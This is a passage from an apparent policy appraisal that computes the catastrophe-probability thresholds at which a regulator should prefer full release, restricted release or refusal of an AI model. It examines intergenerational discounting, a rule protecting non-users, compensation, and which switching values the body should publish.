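The calculation so far counts only living people. Suppose the body also counts 100 later generations, born 30 years apart, each as large as the present one and with an expected 70 healthy years per person. For every person alive today, extinction would then eliminate 40 + 100 × 70 = 7,040 healthy years. The limit against refusal falls to 0.100 ÷ 7,040, or about 1 in 70,000.

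Discounting raises it again. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a benefit 30 years away counts as 0.6398 of a present one at 1.5% a year and as 0.3563 at 3.5%. If each generation counts as that fraction (d) of the one before, the hundred together count as d/(1 − d) generations, because the distant ones add almost nothing. The losses and limits are

1.5%: 40 + 70 × 1.776 = 164 years, so the limit is about 1 in 1,640

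3.5%: 40 + 70 × 0.554 = 79 years, so the limit is about 1 in 790.

These sums discount only between generations. Within a single life, a year at 65 counts as much as a year at five.

The Treasury has since cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026), which would make the limit about 1 in 890. The cut followed Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which also proposed ending the separate rate for health. Analysts would instead convert health into money and could let its value grow by about 2% a year. Discounting at 3% with that growth gives a limit of about 1 in 2,460. An analyst who adopted the new rate but left out the growth would accept nearly three times as much risk as Freeman and Groom's method implies.

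Freeman and Groom recommend discount rates for only the first 125 years, and an explicit analysis of welfare after that. Only four of the hundred generations would be born by then. Counting just those four without discounting gives a limit of 1 in 3,200, so most of the fall to 1 in 70,000 comes from counting people born more than 125 years from now.

The fall also depends on assuming that the model benefits only people alive today. This makes sense if a refusal only delays such technology, so that later generations get it anyway. If refusal meant that nobody ever got it, and every later generation would also have gained 0.1 years, the total gain would be 10.1 years for each person alive today. The undiscounted limit would be 10.1 ÷ 7,040, or about 1 in 700. It would be 1 in 590 at a discount rate of 1.5% and 1 in 510 at 3.5%, so the rate would hardly matter. The body should find out whether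 refusal means delay or permanent loss before it argues about the rate.

### A rule that protects non-users

Finally, suppose the body adopts a rule that an approval may not make non-users worse off, because they didn't choose the risk. Full release fails because non-users lose 0.10 years, even if ε is zero and there is no chance of catastrophe. Restricted release passes. At equal weights, choosing it over full release means giving up 0.0133 healthy years per person, or about 13,300 in a population of a million.

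Restricted release passes with no margin. If it carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, non-users would be worse off in expectation and the rule, read literally, would forbid it. A usable rule therefore needs a small tolerance. It should also account for differences among non-users, because an average of zero could mean that 90% of them gain 0.01 years each and the other 10% lose 0.09 years each.

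The developer might offer to compensate non-users with extra health care. If that care produces a healthy year for £20,000, replacing the 0.10 years each non-user loses would cost £2,000. Compared with restricted release, full release gives one heavy and one light user a combined 0.14 years, worth £2,800 at the same price, so together they could pay for one non-user's care and still gain. The heavy user would have to pay most of it, since the light user's extra 0.02 years is worth only £400. Compensation satisfies the rule only if the rule protects non-users as a group rather than individually.

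### Which judgements change the verdict

The table compares full release with each alternative. Where it gives a probability, full release is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below that figure. Restricted release carries no catastrophic risk in any row.

| Value judgement | Full release better than refusal? | Full release better than restricted release? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no catastrophe | Yes (0.100 years a person) | Yes (0.100 against 0.087) |
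| ε = 10.95, no catastrophe | No (−0.03, summed over three people) | No (−0.03 against +0.33) |
| Equal weights, living people only | Below 1 in 400 | Below 1 in 3,000 |
| The same, plus 100 generations, undiscounted | Below 1 in 70,000 | Below 1 in 528,000 |
| The same, discounted at 1.5% | Below 1 in 1,640 | Below 1 in 12,300 |
| The same, discounted at 3.5% | Below 1 in 790 | Below 1 in 5,900 |
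| Non-users may not lose | No | No |

Giving enough extra weight to the worse off changes the verdict. The verdict is the same whichever survey estimate is used, including the 11 and 3.5 at issue in the exa-cel appraisal.

If there is no risk of catastrophe, full release is better at every ε from zero to 10.95 when non-users lose less than about 0.03 years, and restricted release is better throughout that range when they lose more than 0.14. The body's values affect the decision only when the loss falls between those two figures, so better data on attacks against hospitals might be more useful than another survey about fairness.

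Counting future people affects the decision less often than the drop to 1 in 70,000 suggests. If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 3,000, restricted release is better than full release even if only living people count. If the chance is below 1 in 528,000, full release is better at equal weights even if all hundred generations count in full. The choice between 1.5% and 3.5% changes the decision only if the chance is between 1 in 12,300 and 1 in 5,900, which is a narrow range given that experts' estimates may differ by orders of magnitude.

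The rule protecting non-users changes the verdict because it rules out full release regardless of the other judgements. A body that accepts this rule, or an ε above 2.4, can reject full release without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

When ε is below 2.4, the judgements about fairness and catastrophe interact. At ε = 2, full release is still slightly ahead if there is no chance of catastrophe. Judged ex ante, by each person's prospects, it loses that lead if the chance is above about 1 in 18,000, compared with 1 in 3,000 at equal weights. A body that tested each judgement separately could miss this interaction and approve full release.

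### What the body should publish

The body should first publish the table of groups, with a central estimate and a range for each effect. It should also show weighted results next to unweighted ones, as HM Treasury already requires of British analysts, so that decision-makers can see how the weights change the results.

The body should next report the switching values, the points at which the preferred option changes. HM Treasury requires analysts to include these in the results for the preferred option. If this body prefers restricted release, it should report an ε of 2.4, a loss to non-users of 0.14 years at equal weights, and a 1 in 3,000 chance of catastrophe. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can then see which number they would have to dispute. For effects on later generations, Freeman and Groom recommend showing the undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can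 discuss fairness separately. They recommend using only one discount rate for a given level of risk and time span, and advise against testing others. For extinction, though, the body has good reason to show the limit at more than one rate, since 96 of the hundred generations lie beyond their schedule.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest number to publish, because nobody knows it. Standard ways of reporting uncertainty can also hide the risk. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes. Asaria and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 runs of their screening model, which is enough for bowel cancer. But if an AI model had a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing everyone, a simulation with 1,000 runs would have a 72% chance of containing no catastrophe, and its average would make full release look safe.

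Expert surveys don't supply the missing number either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. That figure is for AI as a whole. If a 5% risk were split equally among 100 releases, each would carry about 1 in 2,000, and this body should choose restricted release even at equal weights. If it were split among 1,000 releases, each would carry about 1 in 20,000, and the body should choose full release at equal weights with only living people counted. The survey doesn't show which division is closer to the truth, or whether the risk comes mostly from a few models.

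The body should therefore publish each estimate it received next to the 1 in 3,000 limit, with the estimator's name and reasoning. If the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, it should say so and explain its decision.
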